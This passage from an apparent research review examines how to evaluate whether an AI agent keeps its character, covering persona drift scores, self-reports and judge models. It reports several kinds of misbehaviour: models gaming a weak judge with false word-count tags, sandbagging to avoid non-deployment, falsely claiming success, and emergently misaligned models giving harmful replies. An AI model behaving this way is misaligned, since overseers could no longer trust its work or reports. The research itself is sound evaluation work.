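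The movement is less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its projection dropped. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range. When the shop sees a jump at turn 20, it can sensibly start by reading the customer's message at that turn.

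To test whether position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges, using ten neutral questions for each role. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests and counted the harmful replies. Openings further from the Assistant end were followed by harmful replies more often, with correlations between .39 and .52 in magnitude. Position therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Much of the remainder depended on the role itself, as the angel and the demon showed.

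There is also evidence that a model's position on the axis influences whether it behaves badly. Lu and colleagues kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a set level on the axis, then gave the models prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability. An evaluator can't test an embedding distance this way, because changing the embedding of a finished reply doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

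The shop probably can't use this method. If it rents a model through a provider's interface, it receives only text, not activations. The provider could compute the projection for the shop, but the results so far come from three open models that were not at the frontier and did not use a reasoning mode. The shop would need evidence from the model it deploys.

### Change without a fault

A drift score measures distance, so it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the change. When OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o, a drift score measured against that version would have risen because the model had become less sycophantic. The shop's score would also rise if the shop corrected an agent that had been promising refunds from the start.

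Berczi and colleagues deal with this by using two scores. One measures how fully a model takes on a persona, including whether it stays in character when asked to step out. The other measures how far the model's conduct moves towards harm on prompts that involve values. Models playing Marie Curie, a harmless control, adopted the persona deeply with almost no harmful change in conduct. A persona called Spiral, which a short seed text can bring out in GPT-4o, scored .81 out of 1 for adoption, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort under a system prompt scored high on both measures. A single drift score would have grouped all three as models that had moved a long way from their usual character.

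Whether a switch to Spiral's mystical voice matters depends on the character the agent was meant to keep. The switch is a lapse if the shop requires a formal manner, even though nobody is harmed, but it may be irrelevant if the shop cares only about refunds. The evaluator has to decide which traits matter before choosing a score.

Defenders of drift scores can reply that a low score is still reassuring. Lu and colleagues found that activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. Berczi and colleagues found no large harmful change unless the model had substantially adopted the persona. But both teams were studying models that had taken on other characters. The shop's agent can break a rule by promising a refund while still sounding like a polite and helpful assistant, and neither result offers much reassurance about that case. A low drift score is therefore better evidence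 that the persona hasn't changed than that the agent has followed every rule.

### Where to put the threshold

The threshold that separates high drift from low has to come from evidence outside the score. Lu and colleagues tried several levels for limiting activations and, based on how the models behaved, chose the one that best reduced harmful replies while preserving ability. Perrier and Bennett's test of whether an agent can state its name and role shows the effect of a poor cut-off. The test counts a description only if it falls within a set distance of the expected one, and every result in their first set of experiments was 0. They caution that this doesn't mean the agent had no identity at all, and suggest relaxing the cut-off.

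A threshold that works on test data may fail in use. Wang's best threshold classified 84% of the synthetic prompts correctly, but half of those prompts were deviations. Suppose it classifies 84% of deviations and 84% of other prompts correctly in a real deployment, where only 2 prompts in every 100 are deviations. It would flag about 17 of the 100, and at least 15 of those warnings would be false. Real sessions also contain text that the test set didn't. Compass at first treated automatic system messages as user messages, and Wang estimates that filtering them out removed about 80% of the false alarms in real sessions.

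Drift scores also need to allow for conversation length, which is why Ding and colleagues measured their drift gap against filler of equal length. To set its own threshold, the shop could take a few hundred past conversations, have careful readers mark the ones in which the agent broke character, and find the score that best separates those from the rest. It should then check the threshold on conversations that weren't used to choose it. The score can be repeatable and unaffected by good prose, but the threshold still depends on how well those readers judged.

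## Whether a model's account of itself matches its behaviour

The shop has the agent's own verdict, a log entry of "pass, character held", but no careful readers yet to help set its threshold. People who trust verdicts and people who trust scores disagree first about whether such an entry is evidence. It is evidence only if the agent would have been less likely to write "pass" if it had broken character.

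How well a model's account of itself matches its behaviour depends largely on what it is describing. A model can give a general self-description, such as "I never promise refunds", without having served any customers. It can reread all 40 turns of a conversation before giving a verdict on the transcript, such as "I promised no refund in this conversation". Researchers have mostly found that general self-descriptions are poor guides to behaviour. Verdicts on a transcript can be much better, but their accuracy depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

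### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers and found that their questionnaire scores hardly matched human ratings of their behaviour. Earlier researchers had used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match might only have meant that the questions didn't suit language models. Contreras therefore asked about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The questionnaire had 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 short scenarios, each with four possible replies. Each of the 30 repetitions took place in a fresh conversation.

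The ratings of the statements fell into five traits:

- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- boldness, or originality and confident opinions
- verbosity, or adding disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for

Contreras observed behaviour by giving each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the same five traits, but none rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

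| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Ceiling for self-report and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The ceiling in the last column is the highest correlation that noise in the two measurements allows, calculated as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of .62 and the self-reports .975, so the ceiling is √(.62 × .975) = .78. The actual correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Careless rating is unlikely to explain this mismatch,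 because people's ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait.

Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of .40 is 71% of the ceiling. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12) and was slightly better at predicting how often the model offered further help (.35).

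On responsiveness, self-reports agreed with the judge models (.53) much better than with people (.18). An evaluator who checked the self-reports only against judge models would have thought them fairly accurate. The reason may be that language models describe themselves and grade others by a shared standard of how a helpful assistant sounds. Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement.

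Contreras calls this finding suggestive. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant in a single test (*p* = .04), but would not be after correcting for testing five traits. With 25 models, Contreras also couldn't rule out that people's ratings, judge models' ratings and self-reports all reflected the same underlying quality with different amounts of noise. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a judge model alone to check an agent's self-report.

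The mismatch between self-report and behaviour may come partly from the form of the question, since a questionnaire could put a model into a survey-taking manner that it doesn't have in ordinary conversation. Contreras's data give this some support, because the statements and the scenarios ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (average correlation −.07) even though they covered the same themes. This doesn't help the shop much, because its log entry takes yet another form, which nobody has checked against the agent's behaviour.

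### Questions closer to the behaviour

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the question more closely to the behaviour. They reworded statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each of 155 statements. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

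After three people checked each dilemma, 2,262 remained, and ten people said which action they preferred. The 25 models tested had to recommend one action in at most two sentences, and did so 20 times per dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these recommendations with the models' self-ratings only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may recommend an action that nearly everyone prefers whatever its general tendency.

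All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but when given dilemmas, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of the scale needn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half the dilemmas. Comparing how models rank avoids that problem, but a model's self-rating often failed to predict whether it would be more or less impulsive, empathetic or assertive than other models.

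They also checked whether each model's advice gave more support to the statements that model agreed with more strongly. On several traits, the relationship was negative. They read this as a general lack of predictive value rather than a stable reversal, so an evaluator can't correct a self-rating by reversing it.

A model can also follow a rule it doesn't mention. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version imitated corrected recipes, and another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. The share of dishes with none of the five rose from 4% to about 90% in both versions.

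Agarwal then asked the models to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five. After training, when there was something to report, the average fell to 0.16 for the imitation version and 0.07 for the reward version. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the imitation data didn't help.

The models did better on a more concrete question. When a trained model was asked which ingredients it would personally use for a particular dish, its answers predicted its later choices with 87.8% accuracy. A guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient was 77.4% accurate. The result covers only one small model and five simple rules, but it suggests that the shop would learn more by asking "How would you answer this customer?" than by asking "What are your rules?" The first question may work better because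 it is close to a behavioural probe.

### Models trained into harmful behaviour

Most of these comparisons are between different models, but the shop has only one agent and needs to know whether the agent's self-description would change if its behaviour did. Two research teams tested this by deliberately causing emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too.

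Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, had a judge model grade ten replies to each, and kept the most harmful grade. They also asked the model to assess itself, for instance as harmless or harmful, in four formats. In one format, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits.

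The models' self-assessed harmfulness closely tracked their measured harmfulness, with a rank correlation of .79 across 15 original, harmful and retrained models. The models had seen no examples of their own bad replies when they assessed themselves.

The models' self-assessments became less accurate after retraining, however. On scales from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged .71 for measured harmfulness and .62 for self-assessed harmfulness. After retraining on correct answers, measured harmfulness was still .43, but self-assessed harmfulness had fallen to .14. The full-size model had largely recovered, while the two smaller ones had not. An evaluator who relied on their self-reports would have thought the repair nearly complete.

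Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained six harmful versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, then showed each one descriptions of a plainly aligned AI system and a plainly misaligned one and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the aligned system every time.

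Those last three versions all gave harmful replies when Weckauff and colleagues kept the worst of ten replies to each question. The insecure-code version did so for 65% of the questions, the legal version for 92% and the security version for 97%. In a partial repeat with Llama 3.1 70B, the six kinds of training data fell into the same two groups, though less sharply.

The two teams share a member and used nearly the same tests of harmfulness, so the differences in their designs matter more than usual.

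| | Vaugrante and colleagues | Weckauff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three sizes of GPT-4.1 | Qwen 2.5 32B, with a partial repeat on Llama 3.1 70B |
| Harmful training data | Wrong trivia answers, insecure code | Insecure code and five kinds of bad advice |
| Main comparison | Models before harmful training, after it and after retraining | Six harmful versions of one model |
| Main self-report | Average rating from 0 to 1 | Choice between two descriptions |

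The form of the self-report explains part of the disagreement. When Weckauff and colleagues also used the rating from 0 to 1, the three versions that always chose the aligned description scored between .28 and .41, compared with .04 for the original Qwen model. These versions' self-reports had shifted towards misalignment, but not far enough to change a choice between two extremes. The insecure-code models in the GPT-4.1 experiment rated their own harmfulness similarly, at .36 on average.

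The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Across original, harmful and retrained models, it can be high simply because the harmful models' self-ratings differ from the others', even if some harmful models don't rate themselves as harmful.

A self-rating may therefore be more useful for measuring drift than for giving a verdict. An evaluator who had recorded a rating of .04 before the training would treat .28 afterwards as a warning, while one who only asked the model to choose between two descriptions would record a pass. Measuring drift requires a rating from before the training and some idea of how far harmless retraining moves it.

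Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model could call itself misaligned without inspecting its internal state. If training has given it a malicious character, it may just be saying what such a character would say. By the same reasoning, an agent that plays a careful, honest shop assistant may report that it was careful and honest because that answer suits the part. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost unrelated, so training could plausibly change one without changing the other.

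### Verdicts on work the model can reread

An agent that judges a finished conversation can use the transcript instead of relying on its general idea of itself. To test how much this helps, Weckauff and colleagues asked each harmful version to predict the grade, from 1 to 5, that a judge would give its reply. Each version made one prediction before it answered and another when it could read its reply.

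Rereading made the predictions only modestly more accurate. With or without it, every model underestimated the harm in its harmful replies and overestimated it in its harmless ones. Predictions clustered around the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, so the errors don't clearly show a bias in the models' own favour. The team had also deliberately damaged these models. An undamaged model might judge its own replies more accurately, but evaluators most need an accurate verdict when something has gone wrong with the model.

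In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answer exactly. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that already tended to report its failures, and trained it further with a reward for correct answers only. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds.

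The 20 resulting models were similar at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Otherwise, they either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of all failures, depending on the run.

Ten of the 20 trained models admitted more failures than the starting model and ten admitted fewer, so training did not simply make them less candid. Very small differences were enough to change the outcome. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects tiny rounding errors. Across six ways of dividing the batches, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

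A missing admission doesn't necessarily mean that the model thinks it succeeded. In this experiment, inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't make them any more consistent. Whether some of these models reported a failure seems to have depended partly on a formatting habit.

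The experiments used small models, but admission rates also varied widely across retrainings of two larger ones, a 7B model and a 32B model, although their puzzle scores varied more as well. The 32B model reported failures because its prompt asked it to. The shop therefore can't assume that an agent that has written honest log entries will keep writing them after its model is updated, even if the new version does the job equally well.

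Feng and colleagues also found that behaviour became much more consistent if training specified when it should occur. After they tied a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question," to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 retrained models used it perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that developers who want dependable self-reports should train for them directly.

### Training a model to confess

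OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report whether it followed its instructions. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, explains whether the model followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can report breaking an instruction without losing reward.

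OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in 50 of 100 cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in only 10, it would have failed to confess 44%.

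Assuming the model never confesses falsely, a pass lowers the chance of a violation from 50% to 8% in the first example, but only from 10% to 5% in the second. OpenAI's tests were meant to produce violations, so they are probably closer to the first example. An ordinary shop conversation may be closer to the second, though it would probably also have fewer missed violations.

One experiment deliberately used a weak judge model that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to deceive the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

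In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Writing a letter with exact word counts is hard, so cheating may be the easiest way to earn the reward. Admitting to the cheating is easy, and the judge can verify the admission by checking the sentence the model points to.

This argument works less well for a pass. A pass is harder to check than a fail, as it also is when a person reads the transcript. If neither the model nor the judge detects a fault, the training may reward a mistaken pass. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't detected. An agent that didn't classify "you should get your money back" as a promise could make the same kind of error.

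Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it usually gave a correct account already. When it had behaved badly, the training made it much more likely to say clearly that it had failed an objective, whereas before it had often said it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Clear confessions appeared to become less common after training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. A shop agent might similarly admit offering a refund without mentioning that it was trying to get a good customer rating.

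Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions put to it in a confession and still leave out what nobody thought to ask about. They regard reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a complementary check. The confession also covers only the latest answer, so it suits a rule such as "never promise a refund", which the model can check one reply at a time. If the model's manner changed gradually over 40 turns, every confession could still report no problem.

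A model can also confess to a fault it does not have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training. A self-reported fail still needs an example that someone can check.

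The shop can test how reliable its agent's log entries are. It could collect 30 old conversations in which readers found a refund promise and 30 in which they found none, and have the agent write a log entry for each. If the agent passed 27 of the first 30 and 29 of the second, a "pass" would be almost no evidence that a conversation contained no refund promise. If it passed only 3 of the first 30, the entries would be useful evidence about refund promises, though not about the rest of the agent's character. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever its provider updated the model.

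## Whether outside readers and judge models give dependable verdicts

The shop could ignore its agent's log entry and give the 40 turns to a person or a judge model. An outside reader didn't write the replies, so whatever caused the agent's errors is less likely to distort the verdict. But outside readers can still misread a reply, skim, or use their own definition of "formal".

### How far people agree

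In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people to judge whether language models stayed in character as chat partners, students and therapy patients. For each of the study's 75 questions, a reader saw the character's background, the conversation so far and one line, and rated the line from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). The judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered only yes or no, so the researchers counted human ratings of 4 or more as a yes.

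On average, two people agreed 69.16% of the time, with a kappa of only .063. The judge agreed with people 76.73% of the time, with a kappa of .400. Both kappas are Fleiss' kappas, which allow for more than two raters. The paper's tables give different averages, 72.91% and .303 between people and 80.03% and .552 between the judge and people. One row of the tables pairs an agreement of 49.60% with a kappa of .504, but these can't describe the same verdicts because kappa is never higher than raw agreement. In both sets of averages, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

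Human agreement was low even by the more favourable figure. Agreement of 69.16% with a kappa of .063 implies that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, as expected if people called roughly four lines in five consistent. The raters hardly agreed on which lines were inconsistent, and those are the lines an evaluator wants to find.

Other groups of readers have agreed more. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students in language processing rated replies against a persona on a five-point rubric. Their agreement was between .57 and .69 on Krippendorff's alpha. This is another chance-corrected measure, and here it gives partial credit when ratings are close. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored answers from GPT-2, a small early language model, to factual, mathematical and other questions. The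 average correlation between two raters was .967. The three statistics aren't directly comparable, but people probably find it easier to agree on whether an answer is good than on whether it is in character.

Some disagreement between readers comes from different standards rather than carelessness. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) object in *PERSONAJUDGE* that judge models usually aim for consensus and ignore variation between evaluators. Their method tries to simulate each evaluator using that person's past judgments, explanations and recorded use of the rating interface. At the shop, one reader may think "No worries!" is too casual for a formal agent, while another has no objection. A vote would hide their disagreement about what "formal" means, so the shop has to define the word in the rubric.

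### Why a judge can match people better than they match each other

Abdulhai and colleagues say they compared the judge with human consensus, which contains less random error than one person's verdict. This may explain how a model could agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

Suppose every line has a correct verdict and each reader independently finds it 80% of the time. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree in .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = 68% of cases. A majority vote of five such readers is right 94.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with the majority in .8 × .942 + .2 × .058 = 76.5% of cases. The judge's 76.5% looks better than the readers' 68%, although the judge is only as accurate as each reader. A fairer test would compare each reader's verdicts with the majority of the other readers,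 and the judge's verdicts with those same majorities.

High agreement with the readers' consensus doesn't show that a judge model's verdicts are correct, because the judge and the readers may miss the same errors. If most readers miss a refund offer that the character shouldn't have made, a judge that also misses it will still agree with them.

The reasons a judge gives can reveal errors that can't be seen in an agreement figure. One of the simulated patients, Alex, is an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who puts his successes down to luck. In a sample conversation, Alex tells the therapist that he feels he is "on borrowed time" and that one wrong move could bring everything down. The judge failed this line on the grounds that fear of failure was at odds with self-doubt. It also failed a line in which Alex says he learned from his father to play down his successes. Most people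 would probably find both lines typical of imposter syndrome. The judge failed three of Alex's five lines, so the conversation scored .4. Nobody could have spotted the problem from that score, though a few printed examples can't show how often it happens.

Errors like these matter more when a judge's verdicts are used in training. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for lines that the judge rated as consistent. Its consistency scores rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% when it played students and 37.6% when it played patients. The same judge supplied both the rewards and these scores, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what this judge scores highly. The researchers report that human ratings supported the improvement, but they acknowledge that their approach may penalise justified changes in tone or perspective.

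### Recognising who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge can't assess how well someone plays a character unless it can recognise the character. Their test shows a model two turns of dialogue from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video. The test identifies the first speaker, and the model has to choose who replies from four described characters (five audience levels for the videos). For the novels and screenplays, the researchers used embeddings to find wrong options that resembled the right one.

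The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of .75 and Ron, the right answer, .10. It rated the reply's tone as too measured for Ron and missed direct evidence in the text.

The two percentages come from different questions. The models' test set excluded every item on which another model, Qwen-max, had put more than 50% confidence in the right answer. This left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items, so the models would probably have scored higher on ordinary dialogue. The 20 human volunteers each answered 50 questions that a third model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues regard this choice as conservative because people did well even on items that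 were hard for a model. But such items may not be hard for people, so the 22-point gap is only a rough estimate.

The models also date from 2025, and newer judges may well do better. In the study, models that reasoned before answering did best, while extra training on role-play data made one family of models worse. Evaluators should therefore be wary of assuming that a model built for role-play is good at grading it.

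The transcript labels each turn, so the shop's judge doesn't need to identify the speaker. The result is more relevant as a warning against judging by style. A judge that identifies Hermione by her measured tone might also pass an agent because it sounds formal, and overlook what the agent promised.

### Three narrow judgments instead of one grade

Li and colleagues tested newer judges and proposed a way to make them less dependent on overall impressions. Their method, PRISM, replaces the single grade with judgments on three aspects of a reply: what it sets out to do (task framing), its attitude to the other person (interpersonal stance), and its wording (linguistic style). It works like this:

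1. For each aspect, the evaluator writes three descriptions based on the persona. Option A fits the persona, B is mixed or unclear, and C does not fit. For the stance of a very agreeable persona, A is warm and accommodating, B is flat or generic, and C is blunt.
2. A judge model receives the dialogue, the reply and the three options in random order. PRISM reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and does not ask for a written grade.
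3. PRISM rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 1, and keeps the one for A.
4. It averages the A values for the three aspects.

For example, if the model assigns .60 to A, .15 to B and .05 to C on task framing, the rescaled value for A is .60/.80 = .75. If stance gets .90 and style gets .30, the final score is the average of the three values, .65. A reader would then check style first, because its value is the lowest.

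To test the method, the researchers built groups that each contained one matching pair of persona and reply, plus mismatched pairs. In the easy set, the mismatched persona had the opposite trait, such as low openness instead of high openness. The hard set used close mismatches from different traits. In one hard example, a friend has helped with a book that is now finished. The agreeable reply thanks the friend warmly, while the extraverted reply thanks the friend and proposes a night out to celebrate.

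The table compares PRISM with judges that gave one grade from 1 to 5. Strict accuracy is the percentage of groups in which the matching pair scored higher than every mismatched pair. The pair score compares the matching pair with one mismatched pair at a time and gives half credit for a tie. AUC compares matching and mismatched pairs across the whole set, not just within a group.

| Evaluator | Easy set, strict | Hard set, strict | Hard set, pair score | Hard set, AUC |
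|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one grade | 97.0 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one grade | 94.9 | 40.9 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5, one grade | 77.8 | 36.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1, one grade | 55.2 | 3.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3 | 60.3 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| People (50 groups per set) | 98.0 | 75.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

GPT-5.4's strict accuracy fell from 97.0% on the easy set to 44.6% on the hard one, but many of the failures must have been ties. A five-point scale produces ties easily, and strict accuracy counts every tie for first place as a failure.

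The other scores imply a minimum number of ties. Each hard group has two mismatched pairs, so 100 groups involve 200 comparisons, and GPT-5.4's pair score of 78.9% equals 157.8 credits. It won both comparisons in 44.6 groups, for 89.2 credits. The 55.4 groups it failed earned the remaining 68.6, or more than one credit each on average. A failed group can earn more than one credit only if the matching pair beats one mismatched pair and ties with the other, which earns 1.5. At least 26.4 of the failed groups must have had such a tie, so a mismatched pair outscored the matching one in at most 29% of groups.

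If GPT-5.4 had broken its ties at random, its strict accuracy would have been between about 58% and 67%, much closer to Qwen2.5's 68.2% with PRISM. PRISM has a large advantage on this measure because it averages probabilities, which rarely produces ties. Comparing the same model with and without PRISM is more informative. With PRISM, Qwen2.5's pair score on the hard set rose from 71.7 to 80.9. This is a real improvement, and it was harder to achieve because the pair score already gives half credit for ties.

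Ties still matter when the shop needs a verdict. If a good reply and a subtly wrong one both get a 4, they both pass. The shop would probably also apply one pass mark to all its transcripts, and AUC is the measure here that best matches that use. GPT-5.4 with one grade had a slightly higher AUC on the hard set than Qwen2.5 with PRISM. PRISM greatly improved weaker judges, but the results don't establish that it beats a strong judge for this purpose.

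Some of the hard cases are debatable. An agreeable person might suggest a night out, and people reached only 75% strict accuracy. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

PRISM's separate aspect scores are a useful but imperfect guide to what went wrong. On the hard set, using Llama 3.1, human annotators had marked PRISM's lowest-scoring aspect as a violation 63.3% of the time. PRISM also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. A shop that cares about refunds would have to add its own question about them.

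### Repeatable verdicts with changing reasons

A judge model can repeat the same verdict and still be wrong, so consistency across runs is not enough reason for an evaluator without trusted labels to trust it. In Shergadwala (2026), *The Stability Trap*, four judge models checked 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against lists of yes-or-no questions. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. For each kind of question, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time on average.

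Their reasons were much less stable. To measure this, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or claim from each explanation, grouped those with nearly the same meaning, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Does the growth section contain a required phrase? | 99% |
| Does the headline work as a punchy slogan? | 83% |
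| Is the tone motivational? | 47% |
| Is the statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |

The low figures for tone are hard to interpret because a judge that quotes "lead" in one run and "transform" in another may have found two good examples of the same quality. The strict grouping could also count a reworded reason as a new one.

Word counts are different, because a text has only one correct count under a given rule. If the most common number appeared in just 19% of runs, the correct one appeared no more often than that, so at least four in five of the stated counts were wrong. The verdict could still be right, since 155 and 185 words are both within a limit of 200. But an auditor who relied on the explanation would be trusting a number that the judge had apparently produced without counting.

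Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything code can check exactly, such as length, format and required phrases, and keeping judge models for questions of meaning. The shop could use a program to find every mention of "refund" or "money back", then have a judge model or a person decide whether each one amounts to a promise.

The Stability Trap experiment measured whether verdicts repeated, not whether they were correct. Tiwari measured both, using two small judge models that run on a local computer. Each judge scored 300 GPT-2 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

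| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | .275 | .340 |
| Average amount by which the judge scored higher than people | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama repeated itself more often but agreed less with the human raters. On mathematics, its correlation with their scores was only .026. The raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain these results.

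The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (.531) than either judge's did with people's, so checking one judge against the other would have given false reassurance. Both were small, older models grading the quality of answers, so we can't infer from their low correlations with people how well a current frontier model would grade character. Contreras's much stronger judges reached .51.

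### The judge's own character

A judge model's training also gives it opinions and a manner, which can affect its grades. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with it. A bare assertion of a view the model had been trained to hold scored 6 or 7 out of 7, higher than a well-made argument for the other side. The models often identified an argument as weak but still gave it a high score.

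The researchers reproduced the bias by fine-tuning a model on a fictional character. This is good evidence that a judge's character can change its scores, because they altered the character themselves. They also found the bias in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging, so it could plausibly affect verdicts on character too. A judge whose training rewarded generosity might treat an unauthorised refund as good service and pass the agent, even though the rubric forbids such refunds.

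*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge how well one another's behaviour fits a written set of values, and gives more weight to the judgments of models that score well themselves. The premise is that a kinder model, for instance, is a better judge of kindness.

Suppose two models rate themselves and each other for kindness by dividing one unit of trust between them. Model A gives itself .6 and model B .4, while model B gives A .8 and itself .2. A simple average would put A at .7. *EigenBench* instead weights each model's ratings by that model's own final score. If A's score is *a* and B's is 1 − *a*, then *a* = .6*a* + .8(1 − *a*), so *a* is about .67.

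This calculation can't test the premise. If most of the models confuse kindness with flattery, they will give flatterers high scores, and the flatterers' judgments will then get extra weight. The work of Zahraei and colleagues supports the idea that character affects judgment, but not that a model with a good character judges well, since a kind judge could be too lenient.

Judge models may also be unreliable because of self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output. *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs* notes that GPT-4 consistently rated its own answers above those of rival models, and that judges which recognise their own writing more accurately tend to favour it more. The paper counts this preference as a bias only when the judge's own answer isn't better.

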